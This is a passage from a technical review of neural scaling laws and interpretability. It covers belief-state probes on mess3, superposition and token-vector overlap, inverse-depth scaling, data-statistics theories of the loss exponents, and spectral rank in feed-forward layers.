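In the 100-million-step run, the probe error stopped falling somewhere after 30 million steps and rose, then appeared to level off. Extrapolating the power law from the 16 shorter runs would not have predicted this rise, and using more seeds would not have helped, because all of those runs ended too early to show it.

Farrugia-Roberts offers a simple explanation: the network may converge on a representation that is close to the Bayesian ideal but slightly different from it. Collect the final-layer activations for a large batch, restricted to some subspace, into one long vector $\gamma(n)$. Let $a$ be the point to which this vector converges and $a+\delta$ the point that would encode the correct beliefs. Suppose that the squared distance to the end point follows a power law,

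$$\lVert\gamma(n)-a\rVert^2 = A n^{-q}.$$

The probe, however, measures the distance to the ideal. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert a+\delta-\gamma(n)\rVert^2 = A n^{-q} - 2\,(\gamma(n)-a)\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Early in training, the network is so far from both points that the gap between them hardly matters, and the first term dominates. The error then looks like a power law. Very late, the first two terms vanish and the error settles at $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. What happens in between depends on the direction of approach. Let $r$ be the distance to the end point, $d$ the length of $\delta$, and $\theta$ the angle between $\delta$ and the line from the end point to the network. The error is then

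$$r^2 - 2rd\cos\theta + d^2.$$

If the angle $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, the network passes closer to the ideal than its end point is. The error falls to a minimum of $d^2\sin^2\theta$ when $r = d\cos\theta$, then rises to a plateau of $d^2$. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the error falls to the plateau without dipping below it.

In one dimension the network passes straight through the ideal. Take a gap of 0.01 and a distance to the end point of $n^{-1/2}$, so that the probe error is $(0.01 - n^{-1/2})^2$:

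| Steps $n$ | Squared distance to the end point | Squared distance to the Bayesian ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00047 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.000047 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000081 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.000098 |

The middle column falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in steps. The right-hand column falls 17-fold between 100 and 1,000 steps, reaches zero, then rises towards 0.0001. So the error seems to fall faster than usual shortly before it starts rising, and an exponent fitted to that period would be too steep.

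Farrugia-Roberts derived the toy model at about 50 million steps, after seeing the error change direction, so its only real forecast was the plateau, which appeared later. With a constant angle and the other parameters fitted to the data, however, the model does not match the observed curve, which suggests that the approach to the end point may not be a strict power law. A plateau could also have other causes, such as the noise that a constant learning rate leaves in the weights, though noise alone would not explain the dip. The change of direction was also observed in only one run. Measures of hidden-state geometry in large language models also change direction during pretraining, so such reversals are not unique to this tiny setting.

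There is independent reason to expect an end point slightly off the ideal. Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time, multiplying and renormalising at each step. Attention instead adds up contributions from all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied small transformers trained on mess3 and found that the first attention step approximates a sum of separate corrections,

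$$\tilde b = \Pr(S) + \sum_{s}\left[\Pr(S\mid x_s)-\Pr(S)\right],$$

where $S$ is the current state and $x_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Applied literally to the sequence A, B with the settings above, the formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which isn't a set of probabilities at all. The correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The feed-forward layer then bends the intermediate values towards the correct ones, but only approximately. The formula was most accurate when a state emitted its preferred symbol with a probability of at most 0.6, so it may describe Farrugia-Roberts's networks less well.

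Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a second candidate in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state hidden Markov model and found that the transformer's weights closely matched those of a predictor that adds up separate contributions from the last eight symbols. Such a predictor can come very close to the Bayesian one without being identical to it. Neither study establishes what Farrugia-Roberts's long run was approaching, but both describe the kind of approximation that the toy model requires.

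### Whether the probe adds anything to the loss

Mess3 is convenient for plotting beliefs but a poor choice for finding out whether they provide information beyond the loss. With these settings, the probability that the next symbol is the preferred symbol of state $i$ is

$$p_i = 0.114 + 0.659\,b_i.$$

The three next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that for mess3, no linear probe can distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only next-token probabilities.

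The loss measures errors in those same probabilities. For small errors $\Delta p_i$, the expected excess loss at one position is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\Delta p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

Replacing $\Delta p_i$ with $0.659\,\Delta b_i$ puts this between about 0.3 and 1.9 times the squared error in belief, summed over the three states. If a network's errors in belief passed directly into its predictions, the two curves would have nearly the same shape. So the fact that both fell together for 10 million steps is weak evidence that internal structure drives behaviour, and Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation.

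But the loss and the probe error need not improve together. The scores that enter the final softmax are linear in the last activations, apart from any normalisation step, so a low loss requires the logarithms of the probabilities to be linearly readable. The probe instead tests whether the beliefs are linearly readable, which for mess3 is equivalent to testing the probabilities themselves. Both can be readable at once, as Balcells and colleagues found in large language models, but training on the loss directly favours only the readability of the logarithms. Very late in training, small improvements in the predictions could therefore raise the probe error. This would explain why training might move a network away from the point where its activations encode the beliefs best. If this explanation is right, the excess loss should keep falling while the probe error rises. Farrugia-Roberts reports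 only the probe error for the long run, so the question is open.

A better test would use a process in which different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues trained a network on such a process, in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply identical probabilities for the next bit. The final layer did not represent these beliefs well, but the activations of all layers combined did. Distances between these representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (0.31). The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols. If probe error were measured over long training on this process, its curve would be much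 harder to explain as another measure of the current prediction error.

Later experiments provide stronger evidence that networks use their belief representations. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting processes, one of them derived from mess3. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original predictions and those the inserted belief implied, although the method did not work for every process they tried. The intervention shows that beliefs affect predictions in a trained network, but not that gradual refinement of the beliefs made the loss fall during training.

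*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) proposes a mechanism that links the two trends for another internal quantity, the scores entering a softmax. In toy models where the softmax has to learn sharply peaked probabilities, these scores grow over training as a power law with exponent 1/3, and their contribution to the loss shrinks with the same exponent. The paper reports that the loss of large language models matches this rate, and that the softmax inside attention is the likely bottleneck. In mess3 the next-symbol probability never exceeds 0.77, so the output probabilities are not sharply peaked, and the mechanism could operate only inside attention.

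### Larger networks and more complex processes

Farrugia-Roberts varied only the number of training steps. A network with more layers or a wider hidden state might represent beliefs more finely. In the toy model, its end point would then be closer to the ideal and its plateau would be lower. It would be natural to plot the plateau's height against model size, but measuring it would require very long runs at each size.

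Follow-up work has varied size much less systematically. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent processes, three of them mess3, into one sequence of symbols. A network could represent the joint belief about all five, which takes 242 dimensions, or a separate belief about each, which takes 10 in total. In networks with a width of 120, the activations came to use about 10 dimensions. Networks with a width of 480 had room for the full joint belief but gave qualitatively similar results. The definition doesn't force this flat trend, and theory predicted it in advance. However, the comparison covers only two widths and concerns how many dimensions the beliefs occupy rather than how accurate they are.

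Ehrlich and colleagues obtained a more extensive trend by increasing the number of interacting processes in the data from two to five and training five networks for each number. Representing each process separately takes eight dimensions per process, while representing $N$ processes jointly takes $9^N-1$ dimensions. With three or more processes, the number of directions that accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations was within one of the value calculated for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions to account for the same share with three, four and five processes. The predicted curve follows from the structure of the data, so it required no fitting, and the trend recurred across seeds. However, the curve predicts the effect of a harder task, not of a larger network.

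Pretrained language models span a wider range of sizes. Dai and colleagues prompted 12 models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with sequences from hidden Markov models. Across model sizes, predictions approached those of the ideal predictor as the prompts grew longer. Balcells and colleagues examined the activations of six models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 40 hidden Markov models chosen partly because language models predict them well. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Some findings were weaker or absent in the smallest model, but the six models came from three families with different architectures and training data, so size may not be the reason. Balcells and colleagues leave the question of whether belief geometry becomes sharper as models grow to future work.

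## Overlap between token vectors as models widen

In the mess3 experiments, a hidden state of 64 dimensions had to represent only three probabilities. A language model, by contrast, may have to represent 50,000 tokens in a hidden state of at most a few thousand dimensions, and at most $m$ vectors in $m$ dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, where a feature is anything the network has to represent separately, such as a token or a concept. The feature vectors then overlap, meaning that the dot product of two of them is not zero, and a network that reads out one feature also picks up a little of the others.

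Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this interference is a main reason the loss of language models falls as a power law. If they are right, a measurable internal property follows its own scaling law and also explains part of the scaling law for loss.

### A toy model with a bottleneck

Their argument starts from a small network, adapted from one that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Each training example is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, in which case its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and otherwise its value is zero. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it with the same matrix $W$:

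$$h = W^{\top}x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $W_i$ of the matrix is the vector for feature $i$, and the loss is the expected squared error $\lVert y-x\rVert^2$.

The network can either represent a few features in separate directions and leave out the rest, or give every feature a vector, with some interference between them. Liu, Liu and Gore varied the degree of superposition without changing the data by adjusting weight decay, a term in the optimizer that usually shrinks all weights a little at each step. With enough weight decay, only the most frequent features keep a vector. With negative values, which pull the length of every row towards 1, even rare features keep one.

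With weak superposition, the ideal network represents the $m$ most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the others. Its loss comes entirely from the features it has not learned. Since the mean square of a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 is 4/3,

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}p_i.$$

If the frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1 and $n$ much larger than $m$, replacing the sum with an integral gives

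$$L \propto \int_m^n i^{-a}\,di \approx \frac{m^{-(a-1)}}{a-1}.$$

The exponent of the loss is therefore $a-1$. For $a = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent. The power law in the loss depends on a power law in the frequencies. When Liu, Liu and Gore made the frequencies fall exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss of weakly superposed networks no longer followed a power law.

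With strong superposition, every feature has a vector of length close to 1, and the loss comes from overlaps between these vectors. Suppose only feature $j$ is active, with value $v$. The hidden vector is then $vW_j$, and the output for another feature $i$ should be zero but receives $v\,W_i\cdot W_j$. The squared error is on the order of $(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$. When many more than $m$ unit vectors spread out as evenly as possible in $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps are about $1/m$. Summing these errors over a fixed number of features gives a loss proportional to $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss.

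This exponent hardly depended on how feature frequencies were distributed in the data. In networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, it was 1.01 for an exponential distribution, 1.0 for a power law with $a = 1.2$ and 0.89 for a linear distribution. Networks with strong superposition also had lower loss than networks of the same width with weak superposition.

The $1/m$ law has a limit, because only about $m^2/2$ vectors can be arranged with nearly equal, small overlaps. Any further features must overlap more, and in the worst case their contribution to the loss falls as $m^{-2(a-1)}$. The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and $2(a-1)$, so it stayed near 1 until $a$ reached about 1.5. This is puzzling because the slower-falling of two summed power laws should dominate at large widths. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that when frequencies are very unequal, training concentrates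 on the common features, so most of the loss comes from the rare ones, but they present the rule as an observation they cannot derive.

### The test on language models

To apply the theory to language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as its vector. In four text collections, token frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent close to 1. A vocabulary of 50,000 is below the limit of $m^2/2$ for any width $m$ above 316. Language models are therefore in the range where strong superposition should give a loss exponent of 1.

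Liu, Liu and Gore measured four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token vector in any model had a length near zero. Since the vocabulary is much larger than the width $m$, this means that the models represent their tokens in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token vectors, after scaling each to length 1, fell roughly as $1/m$. They did not fit a line to these points because of the noise.

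They did fit the loss, using

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_{\setminus m}.$$

The fit used one constant $C$ and one exponent for all models, with a separate $L_{\setminus m}$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test collection. The fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. The paper obtained a similar exponent for Chinchilla by converting from parameter count to width. Parameter counts in that family grow as $m^{2.52}$, so a loss exponent of 0.35 in parameters becomes $2.52 \times 0.35$, or $0.88 \pm 0.06$, in width.

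Both figures are close to the predicted value of 1, but neither isolates the effect of width, because wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge this and argue that well-chosen model shapes keep the losses due to width and depth similar in size, so the two should fall together.

### What random vectors would give

A mean squared overlap of $1/m$ is also what one gets without any training. Take two independent random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in $m$ dimensions, and rotate the axes so that $v$ points along the first one. Their overlap is then $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the $m$ coordinates sum to 1 and have equal expected values, so

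$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot v)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1^2\right] = \frac{1}{m}.$$

Training could not have brought the average much lower. For $n$ unit vectors, let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix $\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}$. They sum to $n$, and the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, sum to $\sum_k\lambda_k^2$. This is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, which gives $n^2/m$. Removing the $n$ self-overlaps and averaging over the remaining pairs gives

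$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

For 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, the lower bound on overlap is 0.00098, while random vectors average 0.00100, so even the best possible arrangement has only 2 percent less overlap than random vectors. A trained model can differ noticeably from random vectors only by having more overlap, for example because the vectors of tokens with related meanings point in similar directions.

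The overlap trend shows that the token vectors of wide language models still spread over nearly all the available dimensions, but not that training organised them in any particular way. If the overlaps mostly reflected real relations between tokens, they should stop falling at some width. Liu takes the absence of such a floor as evidence that language needs many more features than current models have dimensions. Mean squared overlap is easy to forecast by the tests applied to other observables, but this is uninteresting because anyone can predict it from a model's width alone.

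The spread of the overlaps is more informative than their average. In a perfectly even arrangement, all overlaps have the same absolute size, so the variance of the absolute overlaps is zero. For random vectors in many dimensions, it is about $0.36/m$. Liu, Liu and Gore found that among the features with the longest vectors in the toy model, the variance was usually much smaller than for random vectors, except when the frequencies were very unequal. The toy networks had therefore learned an arrangement that chance would not produce. Liu, Liu and Gore report no such comparison for language models, although they calculated the variance of the overlaps for every model as a step in finding the mean square.

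### From overlap to loss

Similar exponents alone don't show that overlap causes the loss curve. Liu, Liu and Gore connect overlap to loss with a calculation for an ideal case, in which the earlier layers make the final hidden state point exactly along the vector of the correct token. Every other token then receives a score proportional to its overlap with that vector. When they expanded the cross-entropy loss for small overlaps, the part that depended on width was proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps. The calculation also assumes that the lengths of the token vectors don't change with width, an assumption the measurements support.

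The toy experiments are the best evidence for a causal link. In them, changing the weight decay changed both the degree of superposition and the loss law, while the data and the width stayed the same. Nobody has done the equivalent in a language model. Small overlaps are not sufficient for a low loss, since an untrained network with random token vectors has a mean squared overlap of $1/m$ at every width, yet predicts no better than a uniform guess. The theory requires that, after training, interference is the main remaining error that depends on width.

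A simpler model shows that this need not produce a $1/m$ law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a predictor that sees one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed random vector of dimension $m$, and only the readout is trained, so the overlaps fall as $1/m$. Yet with plenty of data, the error due to limited width fell as $m^{-(a-1)}$ when token frequencies had an exponent $a$ above 1, exactly as under weak superposition. At $a = 1$, the error was proportional to $\log(n/m)$, where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 would then remove about 15 percent of the error, whereas a $1/m$ law would remove half. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two real text collections.

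The readout in this model is linear and minimises squared error, and Liu accepts that data statistics determine the exponents in such models. The disagreement is about whether transformers, with learned vectors and a softmax, behave differently. Even a $1/m$ loss would not establish superposition as the cause. Liu, Liu and Gore mention an earlier model in which loss also falls inversely with width, because many noisy parts of the network do the same job and their errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task requires.

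### Depth and training time

If width limits how well a model represents features, depth should limit how well it transforms them. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a network might use additional layers. The new layers could handle increasingly abstract features. They could divide a smooth transformation into finer steps, like a numerical method that follows a curve more closely with a smaller step size. Or many layers could compute similar, imperfect versions of the same transformation, so that their errors partly cancel.

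To tell these apart, they measured the angle between each token's hidden state before and after every layer. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between turned it by roughly 26 degrees. About 99.6 percent of tokens followed this pattern. The few that stopped changing early were mostly the first tokens of documents. If later layers handled only the more abstract features, simple tokens should have stopped changing early much more often.

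Across the Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Qwen2.5 and OPT behaved similarly, though several of the last layers in OPT seemed to perform a separate, fixed operation. Any network that divides a given amount of change among more layers will change less at each one, so the trend fits both the smooth-path and the averaging explanations.

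The directions of the updates support averaging. Successive layers' updates in the language models were only weakly correlated, whereas on a smooth path they should point in nearly the same direction. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues had no baseline for how weak this correlation should be, so they trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate random networks of 128 layers. When all layers of the imitated network shared the same weights, its hidden states followed a smooth path, and after enough training the loss fell as a power of depth, with an exponent near 3. When the imitated network's layers had independent weights, the exponent was close to 1, and the updates were small, even and nearly perpendicular, as in the language models.

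Averaging explains the exponent of 1. If $\ell$ layers make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/\ell$. This can hold even if the layers don't all have the same function. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues traced how Pythia-12b completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle and found two groups of layers with different functions. They suggest that averaging happens within each group.

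Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, asked why layers should behave so similarly. In their task, a network sees a set of labelled examples and has to output the average label of the two that most resemble a new input. With ordinary softmax attention, the loss fell as $1/\ell$ towards a floor, regardless of how the variance of the inputs was distributed across directions. With linear attention, which uses no nonlinear function, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. Softmax lets each layer concentrate on the relevant examples, whereas linear attention cannot fully exclude the others. But in the main experiment, all the layers read the same unchanging context and the network averaged their outputs, so the design itself provided the opportunity for averaging. Peng and colleagues also saw signs of $1/\ell$ scaling in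 versions closer to a standard transformer.

The third term concerns training time. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) attributes it to the same slow growth of softmax scores that came up in connection with the belief-state experiments. As the scores grow, the gradients that drive training shrink as a power law, and the loss falls as the training time to the power $-1/3$. Training time $t$ here means the number of steps weighted by the learning rate at each step. Together, the three mechanisms give

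$$L = \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_t}{t^{1/3}} + L_0.$$

Nobody has derived this sum from first principles. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested a version with free exponents on 203 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, using the number of training tokens in place of training time. The exponents were $0.98 \pm 0.08$ for width, $1.2 \pm 0.3$ for depth and $0.30 \pm 0.01$ for data, and the average error was 0.4 percent. They had dropped the 40 runs with the highest loss, most of them early in training, because these did not follow the same power laws.

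The evidence for the depth exponent is the weakest. Depth in the Chinchilla models grows roughly as $m^{0.67}$, so there is little independent variation to separate the two terms in the fit. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, changed the depth exponent to $1.1 \pm 0.2$. Refitting to resampled sets of runs gave 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, but this is hard to reconcile with the original fit's error of 0.3, so it is safer to use the wider range. The formula also predicted randomly chosen held-out runs to within 0.4 percent, but this test is nearly interpolation, and the ordinary Chinchilla law also does well on it.

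For training time, Liu reports fits to intermediate checkpoints of the Pythia models, whose learning rates are known. With the other terms subtracted, the curves for models of different sizes coincided, with exponents close to 1/3.

### The exponent of the Chinchilla law

The formula offers an explanation for the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. For large models $N \approx 12m^2\ell$, so at a fixed parameter count $\ell = N/(12m^2)$. The loss due to model size is then

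$$\frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{12c_\ell m^2}{N}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m^3 = \frac{c_m}{24c_\ell}N, \qquad \frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}.$$

The best width and the best depth are therefore proportional to each other, and both grow as $N^{1/3}$. At this shape the depth term is half as large as the width term, and their sum is

$$\frac{3}{2}\,\frac{c_m}{m} \propto N^{-1/3}.$$

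With the fitted coefficients, Liu puts the best ratio of width to depth at about 70 for large models.

The Chinchilla models don't keep width and depth in proportion, which weakens the evidence from the match between 1/3 and 0.34. If depth grows as $m^{0.67}$, then $N$ grows as $m^{2.67}$, and the width term falls as $N^{-0.37}$ while the depth term falls as $N^{-0.25}$. Over a limited range, their sum would look like a single power law with an exponent between the two. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the three largest GPT-3 models keep width and depth roughly in proportion. They suggest that the smaller ones don't because $12m^2\ell$ is a poor approximation at small widths or because width and depth interact.

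### Explanations that start from the data

On this account, the exponents come from the architecture, and a different corpus would change only the coefficients and the floor. An older family of theories derives the exponents from power laws in the data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, called quanta, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. They assume that the $k$-th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$.

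If the number of quanta a network can learn is proportional to $N$, its remaining loss is the summed frequency of those it has not learned, or $N^{-(a-1)}$. This is the same sum as under weak superposition. For data, suppose that a quantum has to appear a fixed number of times before the network learns it. With $D$ tokens, the network learns every quantum whose frequency is above some threshold proportional to $1/D$, so it gets as far as rank $D^{1/a}$. The loss then falls as

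$$\left(D^{1/a}\right)^{-(a-1)} = D^{-(a-1)/a}.$$

In the quantization model, the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 for parameters corresponds to $a = 1.34$, which implies an exponent of 0.25 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave 0.28. The architecture-based theory predicts 1/3 for both parameters and data, so the two fitted exponents hardly distinguish the theories. The quantization model is also hard to test on this point because nobody can directly count how often each quantum is useful. Token frequencies can't substitute for those counts because their exponent is close to 1, and the formula would then predict no power law.

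Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid this problem by using two exponents, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, that they can measure separately from the loss exponent. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $k$ between them as $k^{-\beta}$. With $k$ tokens of context, the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its limit shrinks as $k^{-\gamma}$.

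Their derivation has three steps. In a corpus of $D$ tokens, random noise in any estimated correlation is of order $D^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which $k^{-\beta}$ equals $D^{-1/2}$. That distance, the useful context, is proportional to $D^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within this range, the loss above its floor is the uncertainty due to the missing longer context:

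$$L - L_0 \propto \left(D^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| Corpus | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

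When GPT-2-style transformers were trained from scratch on different amounts of each corpus, their loss fell at rates consistent with these predictions. As a more detailed test, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss separately for each length of available context, then rescaled the curves using the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The curves largely collapsed onto one, as the theory requires. Estimating $\gamma$ involved training language models, but several architectures gave similar values, so $\gamma$ appears to be a property of the text.

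The tests cover useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. The theory also makes no prediction for width or depth. But within the tested range, the match is hard to reconcile with one universal exponent. Doubling the data should reduce the loss above the floor by about 12 percent on TinyStories and 9 percent on WikiText, compared with 21 percent under a law with exponent 1/3.

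However, Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law loss curves for models trained on random walks on graphs, even though the data contained no explicit power law. Power laws in the data may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a scaling law.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory and Liu's may partly describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues vary the number of distinct tokens, in models with enough parameters and computation that only data limits them. Liu's third term concerns the number of training steps, which increases together with the number of distinct tokens in a normal run that uses each token once. Liu argues that more steps would keep lowering the loss without new text, provided the existing text is good and varied enough.

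One could therefore train the same large model on several corpora with different values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$, varying the number of training steps and the number of distinct tokens separately. If the softmax limits how fast the loss falls, the loss should fall with training time at an exponent near 1/3 on every corpus, as long as the text is varied enough. If the useful context is the limit, the exponent for distinct tokens should differ between corpora by the predicted amount, and more steps on the same text should soon stop lowering the loss.

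The most informative experiment on width would vary width at fixed depth and train the models on artificial corpora whose feature frequencies the researcher sets. The superposition theory predicts a width exponent of 1 for both $a = 1.2$ and $a = 1.4$. If the number of learned features is proportional to width, the quantization theory predicts exponents of 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. Existing model families cannot be used for this comparison because their width and depth vary together and they were trained on text whose feature frequencies nobody controlled.

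The two theories also predict different internal representations. Under quantization, a small model should lack rare features that a larger one has. Under strong superposition, both models should represent those features, but with more interference in the small one. In the models that Liu, Liu and Gore examined, even the smallest, every token vector has nonzero length, which supports superposition for tokens. This is weak evidence about skills and concepts, which may involve many tokens and have no row of their own in the unembedding.

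Changing the overlap at constant width would directly test whether overlap causes loss. Trained models are already close to the lower bound, so it is more useful to increase the overlap, for instance by adding a penalty that confines the token vectors to half of the available dimensions. This would double the mean squared overlap. If interference between token vectors produces the width term, that term should roughly double too, even though the rest of the network has the same width.

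## Effective dimension of feed-forward layers

A network's feed-forward layers can also grow in inner width $w$ while the width $m$ of its hidden state stays the same. Developers usually set $w$ by convention, often at 2.67 or 4 times $m$. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, asked how many of the $w$ directions trained networks use, and whether that number follows a power law as $w$ grows.

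### Hard rank and soft rank

Jha and Reagen counted directions in two ways, both based on the covariance spectrum of the activations after the nonlinear function. Let $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of the total variance along the $i$-th eigenvector. The hard rank, also called the participation ratio, and the soft rank, which is the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, are

$$R_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad R_{\text{soft}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right).$$

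If $k$ directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the hard and soft ranks both equal $k$; otherwise they differ. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to $0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$, so the hard rank is about 1.9. The entropy is $0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94$, so the soft rank is about 2.6.

The hard rank squares each direction's share of the variance, so small shares count for very little. The three minor directions hold 30 percent of the variance but contribute only 0.03 of the 0.52 in the sum of squares, compared with 0.69 of the 0.94 in the entropy. If the same 30 percent were spread over 300 directions instead of three, the soft rank would rise to about 10 and the hard rank only to 2.04. While one direction has 70 percent of the variance, the hard rank can't exceed 1/0.49, however many minor directions there are. The soft rank is never smaller than the hard rank,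 because the logarithm is concave and therefore $\log\sum_i p_i^2 \geq \sum_i p_i\log p_i$.

### The width sweep

Jha and Reagen trained models based on LLaMA, Meta's open language model, from scratch on C4, a collection of web text. They varied the inner width of three base models, with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, using eight values for each: 1, 2, 2.67, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 times $m$. They held depth and $m$ fixed within each sweep, which separates inner width from the other dimensions that usually grow with it, although the total parameter count still rose with $w$.

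They then fitted a power law to the median rank across layers:

| Base model | Soft-rank exponent ($R^2$) | Hard-rank exponent ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.44 (0.25) |
| 130M | 1.07 (0.98) | 0.60 (0.68) |
| 250M | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.41 (0.27) |

These values are from the paper's main plot. The paper's text and a later table differ slightly, mostly in the second decimal place. The only notable difference is the $R^2$ for soft rank at 130M, which is 0.98 in the plot but 0.93 in the text and table. Refitting the published medians also gives 0.93, so 0.98 is probably a mistake.

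With the 130M exponents, doubling the inner width roughly doubles the soft rank but multiplies the hard rank by only 1.5. Jha and Reagen conclude that growth is "tail-first", meaning that added width mostly fills directions with little variance, while the small number of directions that hold most of the variance grows slowly and irregularly. They also suggest using this pattern to choose layer widths.

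The medians themselves show how irregular the growth is. Each cell gives the hard rank, then the soft rank:

| Inner width | 70M | 130M | 250M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m$ | 11 / 112 | 14 / 135 | 20 / 221 |
| $2m$ | 21 / 274 | 30 / 442 | 65 / 655 |
| $2.67m$ | 14 / 271 | 32 / 525 | 26 / 514 |
| $4m$ | 13 / 338 | 25 / 582 | 29 / 717 |
| $5m$ | 10 / 293 | 50 / 1,184 | 59 / 1,136 |
| $6m$ | 11 / 344 | 31 / 964 | 23 / 764 |
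| $7m$ | 48 / 955 | 76 / 1,521 | 66 / 1,593 |
| $8m$ | 46 / 975 | 53 / 1,257 | 80 / 1,777 |

### Whether the trend deserves the name "law"

In the 70M model, the hard rank is 11 at both the narrowest width and six times that width, then jumps to 48. A fit to the first six widths alone gives a slightly negative exponent. The paper's confidence intervals are correspondingly wide, at $0.45 \pm 0.78$ for the 70M model and $0.41 \pm 0.67$ for the 250M model. Both include zero (no growth) and one (growth in proportion to width). The 130M interval excludes zero but just includes one.

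The gap between the two ranks is better supported. In all three models, the soft rank is about 10 times the hard rank at the narrowest width, 23 to 26 times at $4m$, and 21 to 24 times at $8m$. Tail-first growth therefore describes the first fourfold increase in width, but from $4m$ to $8m$ the two ranks grew by similar factors.

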